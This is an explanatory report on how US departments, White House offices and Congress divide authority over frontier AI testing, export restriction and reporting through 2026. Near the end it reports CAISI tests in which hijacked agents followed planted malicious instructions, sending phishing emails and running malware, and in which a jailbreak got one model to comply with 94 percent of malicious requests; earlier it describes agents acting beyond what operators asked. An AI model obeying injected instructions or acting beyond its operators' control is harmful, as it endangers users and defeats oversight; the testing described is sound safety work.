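# How US executive departments divide responsibility for frontier AI

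## What the departments are being asked to do

The United States government has no department for artificial intelligence. Parts of Commerce, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, Treasury, Justice, the intelligence agencies and the White House divide the work among them. They test the most capable AI systems, work out how an enemy might use them, control their export, buy them for the military and defend computer networks against them. Presidents assigned most of these tasks by presidential order, and sometimes withdrew them. Congress has passed very little legislation on the subject.

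### Frontier models and four hazards

The Congressional Research Service, in *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026), defines frontier models as the most advanced foundation models, which are general-purpose AI models trained on large datasets and usable for many tasks. The military and the national security agencies have reportedly used Claude, Anthropic's model family, for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, while other customers use it to write letters. This generality explains much of the confusion over which department is responsible, because departments divide their work by subject and a frontier model falls under nearly every subject.

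Under Executive Order 14434 of September 29, 2026 (full text in the Hindustan Times, *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*), federal agencies must write "super intelligence" and "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI" in their letters, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents. The new term has the same legal meaning as the old one, defined in *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)*, and only Congress can change that definition, as the law firm Arnold & Porter notes in *What’s In A Name?* (2026).

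Four hazards concern officials most. One is AI-enabled cyberattack. A model that can find an unknown software flaw and write the code to exploit it gives a mediocre attacker the skills of a good one. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026 is almost entirely about this hazard.

Another concern is that a model could help someone make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons by coaching them through steps that used to take years of training. Commerce's testing center, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI, called CAISI until autumn 2026), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, NIST gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples of the risks the center will focus on, but not nuclear weapons.

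Theft of model weights is a different kind of hazard because the harm starts with a copied file. Weights are the billions of numbers that make up a model. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a private copy, as the legal site Lawfare explains. The developer can't monitor that copy or switch it off.

Loss of control over AI agents is the hazard that official policy addresses least. An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a browser or a command line, to carry out a long task by itself. The danger is that it does things nobody asked for and its operators can't stop it in time. On the day of the renaming order, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary promises. According to Arnold & Porter's summary, these include controls to keep models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways. Order 14409 has no equivalent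 provision. The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), interprets that order as continuing a shift from AI safety, meaning whether a system follows human values, to AI security, meaning its protection from outside threats. That definition of security doesn't clearly cover an agent that misbehaves without an outside attacker.

### Seven functions

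Dealing with these hazards takes seven kinds of work. The first is finding out which models exist, because a company can train one for months without any official knowing. Order 14409 therefore provides for a channel through which a developer can submit an unfinished model and ask whether it counts as a "covered frontier model", meaning one whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. The second is testing the models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes an arrangement with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI under which CAISI evaluates their models before release.

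A test produces a result, such as the share of practice break-ins a model completes. Judging the threat means deciding how bad that result is, which requires knowing who might attack, with what skill and against which targets. For cyber capabilities, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department's signals intelligence agency, makes that judgment and decides whether a model is "covered". Setting standards is slower and more public. NIST, for example, drafts guidelines for securing AI systems and helps industry write voluntary standards.

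Restrictions on access or release affect a company immediately. On June 12, 2026, Commerce required Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, from using two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic switched both models off for all its customers, and Commerce lifted the restriction on June 30, according to the trade outlet MeriTalk. S&P Global describes the outcome as a partial reversal.

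Even within the Commerce Department, the office that restricts a model relies on a different office to assess its risks. Undersecretary Kessler, who runs Commerce's export control bureau, told Representative Pramila Jayapal that the restriction rested on "our evaluation of the risks". When she pressed him on whether his bureau had done the analysis, he said that NIST's center, elsewhere in Commerce, handled that assessment, S&P Global reports.

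Responding to incidents means making repairs after a flaw or an attack is discovered. In Order 14409, Trump told Treasury to form a clearinghouse that checks reported software flaws, decides which to fix first and distributes the patches. Coordinating means making sure all these people work together. On December 3, 2026, for instance, members of the Super Intelligence Force, the White House's AI task force, met the six signatories of the Accord to agree on dates for audits and internal controls, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

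### What each kind of authority can demand

The demands an official can make of a company depend on the legal document that supports them. From strongest to weakest, these documents are statutes, regulations, executive orders, national security memoranda and voluntary agreements.

A statute, or act of Congress, can require every company in an industry to hand over information, apply for a license or stop selling, with fines or prison for refusal. It stays in force until Congress repeals it or a court strikes it down. Hardly any statutes exist for frontier models. The law firm Steptoe (2026) tracks federal AI bills on selected topics, and on August 3 its list of enacted laws had one entry, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, which concerns intimate images published without consent. The Congressional Research Service mentions a House bill, H.R. 6356, that would require testing of certain models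 before deployment. In the meantime, officials use the computer crime statutes and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which are older laws written for other purposes.

Agencies write regulations under powers that Congress gave them. A regulation binds companies as a statute does, but it can't go further than the statute behind it allows, and the agency usually has to publish a draft and take comments, which is slow. Under export law, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can act faster by sending one company an "is informed" letter, which immediately imposes a license requirement on that company. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) describes the letter as an informal tool for particular exporters and products, and Lawfare notes that BIS had used such letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China.

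The June restriction on Anthropic stretched this power. The government published neither the order nor its legal basis, but Just Security, another legal site, thinks the 2018 act is the most likely basis. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the restriction was new in treating access to a model as itself an export. Earlier controls had covered chips and, briefly, model weights.

An executive order is the president's instruction to the officials who work for him. He can tell them to use powers they already have and set deadlines, but he cannot use an order to create a power over companies that neither the Constitution nor Congress has given him. The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) illustrates these limits. It gave Treasury, the NSA and Homeland Security's cyber agency 60 days to design a voluntary framework in which developers give the government access to covered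 models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. Trump also included a clause that bars anyone from reading the section as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance.

Orders have two further weaknesses. They provide no money, and the Congressional Research Service notes that Treasury had made no specific request for clearinghouse funds for fiscal year 2027. A president can also cancel them with a single line of text, as Trump did on January 20, 2025 with Order 14110, the Biden administration's main order on AI.

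A national security memorandum binds officials much as an order does, but the president addresses it to named people in defense, intelligence and related fields, and he may keep parts of it secret. AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, classes Biden's memorandum of October 2024 (NSM-25) as applying mainly to the government rather than the private sector. In June 2026, Trump replaced it with *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which he addressed to fifteen officials. They do not include the secretary of health or the secretary of commerce, whose department houses the testing center.

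Such a memorandum can still hurt a company that sells to the government. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) read NSPM-11 as requiring agency heads to end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" contrary to administration policy. Trump had already used federal purchasing to apply pressure on February 27, 2026, when he told all agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after a dispute over military uses. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the same day that his department would designate the company a supply-chain risk. A developer with no federal contracts has much less to fear from such pressure.

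A voluntary agreement can include anything the company will accept, even terms no agency could compel, such as access to an unreleased model. But the company can also refuse or leave. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps in coverage if major developers stay out of the Order 14409 framework. A company's public promises do have some legal weight. Arnold & Porter mentions lawsuits over deceptive practices, and action by the Securities and Exchange Commission if a listed company misleads its investors about what it does.

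HSF Kramer doubts that the review before release is as voluntary as the order says, given what happened to Anthropic ten days later. The doubt seems fair, though the pressure is odd because officials had found a way to cut off a model at once, while no act of Congress required its developer to let them test it first.

### Departments, agencies and White House offices

A department, such as Commerce or Energy, has a secretary in the president's cabinet, a budget from Congress and powers that statutes usually give to the secretary. Agencies within the department do the specialized work. NIST and BIS are part of Commerce, the NSA is part of the Defense Department (called the Department of War in many official papers since September 2025), and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is part of Homeland Security. CAISI is a center within NIST. Presidential orders follow this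 hierarchy. For example, Order 14409 assigns a task for the NSA to the secretary of war, "through the Director of NSA".

White House offices work for the president directly. The Office of Management and Budget oversees spending, the National Cyber Director advises on cyber policy, and the Assistant to the President for Science and Technology is the science adviser. They can call departments to a meeting and press them to agree, but they don't run laboratories or license products. The Director of National Intelligence heads a separate office, outside both the White House and the departments, and oversees the intelligence agencies. The current director, Jay Clayton, also leads the Super Intelligence Force (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

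### Who does what, December 2026

In the table, S stands for statute, O for a presidential order, memorandum or other instruction, and V for voluntary agreement. O/V means the president gave an agency the task but a company decides whether to take part.

CAISSI gets its assignments from the commerce secretary rather than the president. Its marks are V because its access to unreleased models depends on agreements and because it can't instruct other departments. NIST's work on AI standards has a basis in statute, but companies don't have to follow the standards. Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and Defense outside the NSA have testing marks because NSPM-11 requires them to work with industry on the security of data centers and advanced AI. The Congressional Research Service thinks this could include joint testing. Justice prosecutes under ordinary criminal law, and on November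 5 it set up its own task force against criminals and foreign states that abuse AI. Engadget describes the task force in *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

Health's row is empty because Order 14409 gives the department no named role and NSPM-11 is not addressed to it. Health keeps its general powers over disease outbreaks. No S appears in the columns for learning what exists and for testing.

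| Body | Learning what exists | Testing | Judging the threat | Setting standards | Restricting access or release | Responding to incidents | Coordinating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, with CAISSI (Commerce) | V | V | V | S | – | – | V |
| BIS (Commerce) | – | – | – | – | S | – | – |
| NSA (Defense) | O/V | O/V | O | – | – | O | – |
| Defense outside the NSA | – | O/V | – | – | S, as a buyer only | – | – |
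| Treasury | O/V | O/V | – | – | – | O | – |
| CISA (Homeland Security) | O/V | O/V | – | S, for federal systems only | – | O | – |
| Energy | – | O/V | – | – | – | – | – |
| Justice | – | – | – | – | – | S | – |
| Health and Human Services | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Director of National Intelligence | – | O/V | S, for foreign threats in general | – | – | – | – |
| White House offices | – | – | – | – | – | – | O |
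| Super Intelligence Force | – | – | – | V, through the Accord | – | – | O |

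## Mandates made and unmade by presidential order

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023, and President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The order had given AI assignments to the departments of Commerce, Energy, Homeland Security, Treasury and Defense.

In an executive order, the president assigns work by naming an official, a task and a deadline, counted in days from signing. The Treasury secretary, for example, had 150 days to publish a report on how financial institutions should manage AI-related cyber risks.

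### Order 14110 and the duty to report

The order (Federal Register, 2023) gave Commerce and Energy 270 days to complete separate testing assignments. Commerce, through NIST, had to write guidelines for red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. Energy had to plan tools to test whether a model's output could pose a nuclear, biological, chemical or infrastructure threat, and build them as far as its funding allowed. Homeland Security had to incorporate NIST's risk guidance into its safety guidelines for operators of critical infrastructure. White House officials would then coordinate steps to make parts of those guidelines mandatory.

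Biden gave Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from anyone developing a "dual-use foundation model", a broadly capable model that could seriously threaten security or public health. A developer had to disclose its training plans, who held the model's weights and how it protected them, and the results of its red-team tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' locations and computing power.

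Until Commerce set its own thresholds, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. The threshold for a cluster was 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster at that threshold, running at full capacity, would need about twelve days to perform 10²⁶ operations.

Biden based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act of 1950, under which a president can demand records and sworn testimony to study whether American industry can supply the national defense. The act was an awkward fit for his order. The Mercatus Center, a think tank at George Mason University, noted that the order also grew out of worries about discrimination and lost jobs, which have little to do with military supply. When Commerce's export control bureau, BIS, proposed a permanent reporting rule in the Federal Register (2024), it argued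 that makers of aircraft, tanks and missile launchers were already using AI, so the government had to know which models were reliable and secure enough for that use. BIS mentioned the risk of enemies using a model to develop weapons only at the end of its argument.

BIS had begun with a one-time mandatory survey on January 26, 2024, two days before the deadline. Under the rule it proposed on September 11, a company would have had to email BIS every quarter about any training run or cluster above the thresholds that it planned for the next six months. It would then have had 30 days to answer BIS's questions. A company that stopped such work would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row. BIS estimated that between zero and fifteen companies were over the thresholds and that the paperwork would take them a total of 5,000 hours a year.

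The comment period closed on October 11. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) still listed the rule as a proposal in mid-November, two months before Trump revoked the executive order it was based on.

### NSM-25's timetable

On October 24, 2024, Biden issued NSM-25, the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. It divided testing largely by whether the work was classified. Commerce's center, then called AISI, would lead voluntary, unclassified tests before release, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and "system autonomy". The NSA would run classified tests of how much a model could speed up offensive cyber operations. Energy would handle nuclear and radiological risks, mainly through its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA),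 which would build facilities where testers could use restricted nuclear data.

AISI was also the government's main channel to the developers. If any agency concluded that a model could seriously harm public safety, AISI would tell the company. Every agency that tested models or paid for tests had to send AISI the results within 30 days, subject to secrecy rules.

Energy, Homeland Security and AISI had to write a joint roadmap for the classified chemical and biological tests, which were not assigned to any single agency. The roadmap had to include safeguards so that nobody would mistake the tests for work on weapons. Homeland Security would also supply threat information and help interpret results. Health and several other bodies shared the vaguer task of supporting the use of AI and powerful computers for biosafety, for instance to screen orders for synthetic DNA.

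| Body | Task under NSM-25 | Days allowed | Date due |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA, through its AI Security Center | Develop the capability for rapid classified cyber tests | 120 | February 21, 2025 |
| Energy, mainly through the NNSA | Seek to develop the capability for rapid nuclear and radiological tests | 120 | February 21, 2025 |
| Energy | Complete initial nuclear and radiological evaluations of a frontier model | 180 | April 22, 2025 |
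| Commerce, through AISI | Pursue tests of at least two unreleased models; issue guidance for developers | 180 | April 22, 2025 |
| Energy, Homeland Security and AISI | Write the roadmap for classified chemical and biological tests | 210 | May 22, 2025 |
| Defense, Health, Energy, Homeland Security, the National Science Foundation and others | Support AI tools for biosafety and biosecurity | 240 | June 21, 2025 |
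| Energy | Start a pilot project with facilities for classified chemical and biological tests | 270 | July 21, 2025 |
| AISI and Energy, separately | Send the president a first annual report on test results | 270 | July 21, 2025 |
| White House science, security and pandemic offices | Develop guidance on computer-based biological and chemical research | 540 | April 17, 2026 |

Biden left office 88 days after signing, before any of these deadlines, so the testing program depended on officials who had not helped design it.

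### How Trump withdrew them

Trump revoked Order 14110 in item (ggg) of a list of rescissions, according to Counsel Stack's *Definitions*, an annotated copy of the statutory definition of AI. This ended the order's instructions to agencies, but not the guidelines and programs they had already produced under it. Three days later, in Order 14179, he told his science adviser, his adviser for AI and crypto and his national security adviser to review everything agencies had done under the old order. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind anything that hindered American "AI dominance", as far as the law allowed, and grant exemptions in the meantime if they couldn't do so immediately.

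A finished regulation was not much harder to undo. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would rescind Biden's rule on AI chip exports and not enforce it, two days before the rule was due to take effect, according to Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025).

Order 14179 also gave the three advisers 180 days to write an action plan, which the White House published in July 2025 as *America's AI Action Plan*. The plan called for Commerce's center, by then named CAISI, to lead evaluations of frontier models for national security risks, together with agencies that had expertise in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. This was close to what Biden had wanted from the center, but it was a recommendation rather than an order with deadlines.

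NSM-25 lasted much longer than Order 14110. Trump rescinded the memorandum and its associated guidance more than sixteen months into his term, in one sentence of NSPM-11, the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026). By then every deadline in the testing program had passed.

Biden addressed his memorandum to 26 officials, and Trump addressed his to 15. The officials Trump dropped include the secretaries of commerce and health and the heads of the National Science Foundation and the White House pandemic office. Being left off the list doesn't necessarily mean having no role, because the NSA director isn't on it either but has several tasks in the text. Commerce and Health, however, have no named task in the public text.

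The two memoranda also have different subjects. Biden's covered both the government's own use of AI and the danger that commercial models pose to the public. NSPM-11 aims to speed up adoption by the military and intelligence agencies and protect American models from foreign theft, according to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). Given those aims, leaving out the health secretary is understandable. But the memorandum does not replace the roadmap for chemical and biological tests, and Order 14409, which Trump signed three days earlier, is about cyber capabilities. A classified annex to NSPM-11, due in early September 2026, may fill some of the gap.

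### What happened to three of the tasks

Company reporting ended, although it had the strongest legal basis. BIS cited three authorities for its proposed rule: the Defense Production Act, a 2012 order that delegates powers under the act, and Order 14110. Trump revoked only Order 14110, but without a new instruction to Commerce, BIS had little reason to pursue the rule, and the companies had not agreed to keep reporting. A later president could revive the duty by giving Commerce that instruction.

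Trump's own reporting measures have been weaker. In a December 2025 order, the White House (2025) asked the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, an independent regulator, to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. Order 14409 gives developers a voluntary channel for telling the government about new models. Officials therefore again learn about unreleased models mostly from companies that choose to tell them.

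Pre-release testing survived the revocation of Order 14110 much better, though no statute required it. Biden's order had assigned the work to NIST, and Commerce had set up AISI there, so revoking the order didn't close the center. In June 2025 Commerce renamed it CAISI, dropping "safety" from the title. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, said that the center had had "many of the same functions" under both presidents, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for CAISI for fiscal year 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). CAISI also kept signing testing agreements with developers, which don't depend on a presidential order.

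The center lost its formal place among the other agencies. When Trump rescinded NSM-25, he also ended the requirement to send the center test results within 30 days. Under NSPM-11, agencies that work with AI companies on security need only coordinate "when practicable". Trump has since revived part of the older program at other agencies. The Congressional Research Service notes that some tasks in Order 14409 resemble tasks in Order 14110, but Trump put Treasury, the NSA and Homeland Security's cyber agency in charge of designing early access to models.

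The future of nuclear-risk testing is harder to judge. Biden assigned it to Energy twice, in general terms in 2023 and in detail in 2024, and Trump withdrew both assignments. In NSPM-11, Trump tells Energy to help companies protect their models, which may include joint red-team exercises, but the public text doesn't mention testing models for nuclear knowledge. Energy still has a reason to run such tests, because the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 protects restricted nuclear data, and a model that discloses such data is a problem for the department whatever the president has ordered. Biden relied on the same law in NSM-25 when he asked Energy to recommend ways of preventing disclosure.

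The Department of Energy can continue to test AI models, and its laboratories have the specialists to do so. But no public order now requires the department to evaluate a model within 30 days of receiving it or to report the results to the president every year.

The reporting requirement had the strongest statutory basis, yet it ended, while CAISI's testing continued without a statute behind it. The Defense Production Act allows a president to demand reports but doesn't require it. CAISI already had staff doing the testing, a small budget and companies willing to sign agreements. These seem to have mattered more in practice than an unused legal power, at least while the president had no strong objection to the work.

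### Are orders too fragile?

Obernolte argues for a statute because it is "unhealthy" to have "every successive administration spin up a brand-new agency". The reporting rule's timeline supports his argument. BIS took more than ten months after Order 14110 to publish a draft, which left about four months to read the comments and finish the rule before the presidency changed hands. An executive order is poorly suited to a task that takes years to set up, because it may last only until the next inauguration.

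The best defense of using presidential orders is that Congress is even slower. A Senate bill to put the center into statute passed committee by voice vote in 2024 but never became law, and its sponsors had to start again in February 2026. That spring, models such as Anthropic's Mythos, which can rapidly find flaws across computer networks, alarmed officials, and in June Trump issued Order 14409 and NSPM-11 within one week. An order is also easy to correct if the technology changes or the first attempt was clumsy.

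That reply works better for instructions to the government's own staff than for duties on companies. A president can tell the NSA to start testing models tomorrow, and the agency needs no new legal power to do it, but imposing duties on companies requires a statute anyway.

A statute can also be flexible. Congress wrote the Defense Production Act decades before anyone trained a large AI model, and BIS could still use it to survey AI developers. A new law could set the duty to report and leave the technical thresholds to Commerce. BIS already adjusted one such threshold in its 2024 proposal, raising the network speed that defines a large cluster from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. Such a law could provide most of the flexibility that defenders of executive orders want without letting the duty lapse at each change of president.

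### The bills to make the center permanent

Congress had not written the center into law by early December 2026, although the idea has support in both parties. In June, Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a wide-ranging draft bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). It would authorize $100 million a year for the center for three years and require large developers to report critical safety incidents, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. It would also stop states from regulating the development of frontier models, a much more contentious proposal.

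Three weeks later the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a narrower bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), which would add the center to the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. Obernolte sponsored this bill too, and he called the $20 million a year in it "insufficient". Roll Call reports that he offered one amendment to raise the figure to $100 million and another to lift a cap on how many technical experts the center could hire, then withdrew both because nobody yet knew the right numbers. Even at $100 million, the bill would only authorize the spending, and Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year.

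Senators Maria Cantwell, Todd Young and two colleagues introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act on February 26. It would make the center permanent and require NIST to develop red-teaming capabilities, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*.

The White House also supports codifying the center, though perhaps in a different form. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, told a House hearing that the center should focus on what NIST is "really good at", meaning standards. Such a law would keep the center open but could reduce its testing. Under the American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on November 10, Commerce would write the regulations and the NSA would conduct mandatory reviews before release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*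 reports that a developer could proceed with release if the government missed its deadline.

The fastest way to pass any of this would be the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century and has already used to give the Defense Department statutory AI duties. The research group LawAI notes that the act for fiscal year 2026 required the department to set up a steering committee on advanced AI and develop a standard way to assess the models it uses.

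By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the next defense bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). In early December, congressional leaders agreed to attach three measures on chips and chipmaking equipment and expected to release the final text within days (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). None of the three would make the Commerce center permanent, and it was still unconfirmed whether another part of the package would.

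Any bill that doesn't pass by early January expires with the current Congress, and its sponsors have to introduce it again. After the November elections, Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in the next Congress, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Obernolte, who has done the most for the center in the House, will be in the minority.

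Trahan is already rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without her co-author. Her new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one and would expand the reporting of safety incidents. It would also require disclosure and audits when companies use AI systems to build new models with little human involvement. The bill would restore some of the company reporting that ended when Order 14110 was revoked, and it would do so through a statute, which a president couldn't revoke alone.

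Lau and colleagues note that some incoming Democratic chairs are lobbying against a special House committee on AI because they want to keep the subject for their own committees. Votes are the larger obstacle, since 56 senators are four short of the 60 needed to end a filibuster and Trump can veto whatever passes. A modest bill for the center, which Republicans and the White House already support, has a better chance than a reporting duty that many of them may oppose.

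## Commerce's testing center and the TRAINS taskforce

The Commerce center that these bills would make permanent has tested AI models since the Biden administration. It has had three names in that time and has never had a legal right to access any models. Its staff also chair TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a taskforce that brings in specialists from other departments to help with the testing.

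### How a test proceeds

The center reaches an agreement with a developer before testing its unreleased models. Anthropic and OpenAI made the first agreements, which covered joint safety assessments and research on reducing risks, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the number of developers to five. NIST said CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to match Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's instructions and the White House's 2025 action plan.

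The administration did not disclose the details of the agreements or any controls that might follow from a bad result, according to *US to evaluate upcoming models*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, described her company's agreement in general terms as joint work to test frontier models, assess their safeguards and reduce risks to national security and public safety, Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI* reports. The public doesn't know how early a company must hand over a model or how long the testers have to evaluate it.

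The developer then gives the testers access, often to a version with reduced safeguards or none. Safeguards are the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests and the filters that catch what it doesn't refuse. A tester who asks a fully safeguarded model for help breaking into a network learns mostly how good the safeguards are. Removing them shows what the model could do for someone who had stolen its weights or found a way around its refusals. These results overstate the danger from an ordinary customer's account, and officials have to allow for that when they read them.

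Testers examine one field at a time, often with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks given to many models and scored the same way. The tasks in a hacking benchmark are practice targets, while those in a chemistry benchmark may be written questions. In October 2026 Scale AI, a company that makes training data and tests for AI models, published DualChem, the first benchmark from its partnership with the center. Experts chose its 600 questions about chemistry with both beneficial and harmful uses, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which generally answered about half the questions correctly. The best scored roughly 67 percent. The models usually answered even the questions they identified as potentially dangerous. A test like this measures whether a model can answer correctly and whether it will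 answer dangerous questions. Finding out whether a novice could then succeed in a laboratory would take trials with people.

Civilian testers can't judge some answers. The facts needed to check a model's advice on nuclear weapons, for instance, may be secret, so the evaluator would need a clearance and a secure place to work. The agreements allow tests in classified environments, and evaluators from other agencies may take part. NIST doesn't say how often either happens.

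After an evaluation, the center shares information with the developer, which decides what to change. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. NIST gave no breakdown by company or subject, so outsiders cannot tell how many covered biological weapons, or in how much depth.

The center sometimes publishes reports, including evaluations of models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. But CAISI needed no agreement to test those models because they are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. White House officials told CAISI in June 2026 to stop issuing public assessments, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, although one more appeared in July.

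### What the center can't require

The center can't require a developer to hand over a model, delay a release or fix a flaw. Nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to listen to it, as the news site Transformer points out in *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. If its testers found a serious flaw just before a launch, they could warn the company and other officials, but the company could still launch.

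Undersecretary Kessler defended the June restriction on Anthropic's models by citing the center's risk assessment. Transformer reports that the center seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, but that rival advisers to the president shaped the decision and the test results had little influence. Both accounts could be true, since officials can cite an assessment that didn't affect their decision.

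The center's lack of power may help it get good access. A company takes little risk in giving a model without safeguards to an office that can't punish it, and OpenAI has lobbied for CAISI to have more resources and responsibilities. AI analysts told the Hindustan Times that developers might change their release plans if they feared that national security officials would call a model risky and slow it down. But the arrangement works only as long as developers want it to.

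There is little public evidence that CAISI's tests change products. Transformer reviewed the documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable. Both companies' documents list several vulnerabilities found by Britain's AI Security Institute and none found by CAISI. Developers choose what to include, and CAISI may have reported findings that they left out. But these documents are one of the few places where outsiders might see its influence.

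Some critics wonder what government testing is for when the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI are already promoting independent evaluation firms. Logan Koepke of the nonprofit Upturn calls the government's mission "unclear" in the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). According to MeriTalk, Representative Gottheimer answers that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. His point about clearances is stronger than his point about capacity, because the center has little capacity itself. As the Associated Press notes, AI companies can limit a private evaluator's access or drop it. Developers can also refuse the center, though, so independence is a weaker argument for government testing than it seems.

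Two bills would attach consequences to testing, but neither would let the center block a model. The draft by Obernolte and Trahan would move the center out of NIST but keep it in Commerce, and have it license private auditors. Large developers would need a licensed auditor but wouldn't have to follow the auditor's advice. Under Gottheimer and Lawler's bill, developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing a model.

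### A change of purpose

As AISI, the center took a broad view of AI risks, and its tasks under NSM-25 included testing for "system autonomy", a model's capacity to act by itself. When Lutnick re-established it as CAISI in June 2025, he made it the industry's main government contact for testing and research on commercial AI. The center now says it focuses on "demonstrable risks". NIST's examples of these risks don't include autonomy, though the center may well test for it anyway.

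The action plan of July 2025 gave CAISI a different kind of work, much of it closer to monitoring a rival than to checking whether a domestic product is safe to release. It had the center evaluate frontier models from China, compare American systems with those of adversaries, track the adoption of foreign AI, and look for security holes and foreign influence in it. The center also studies whether hostile actors could tamper with the data used to train American models, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*.

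The center's sister consortium, which NIST set up in 2024 to advise on measuring AI safety, grew to about 280 companies, universities and other organizations. In May 2026 NIST took "safety" out of the consortium's name too and divided its work among six groups, including one on chemical and biological security. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that NIST had not published records of the consortium's meetings or accomplishments.

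The center's daily work changed less than the titles. Two people familiar with the center told Transformer in July 2026 that it was testing and researching frontier models as it always had. It has also started an initiative on standards for AI agents, meant to make them secure and able to work with one another, according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026). But Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluation, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard way to test how safely agents act. Older methods check only the outcome, such as whether an agent booked the right flight, and miss serious mistakes made on the way.

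The name CAISSI followed Trump's renaming order, and there is no public sign that new tasks came with it.

### What CAISI found in Chinese models

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (September 30, 2025) compares three DeepSeek models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic on 19 benchmarks, including private ones CAISI built with universities and other federal agencies.

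The largest differences were in security. CAISI exposed AI agents in a simulated environment to malicious instructions designed to divert them from the user's task. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow these instructions than agents running on American frontier models. Some of the hijacked agents sent phishing emails or downloaded and ran malware. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a trick for getting past a model's refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

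Lutnick presented these results as proof that "American AI dominates", which made a technical report look like advocacy. CAISI's later work suggests that the testers themselves were more even-handed. In 2025 they found that one American model cost 35 percent less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. In their next DeepSeek evaluation, they reported that the Chinese model was usually cheaper.

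CAISI released that evaluation, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, on May 1, 2026. By DeepSeek's own figures, the model was about level with American models released two months earlier, but CAISI estimated that it was about eight months behind.

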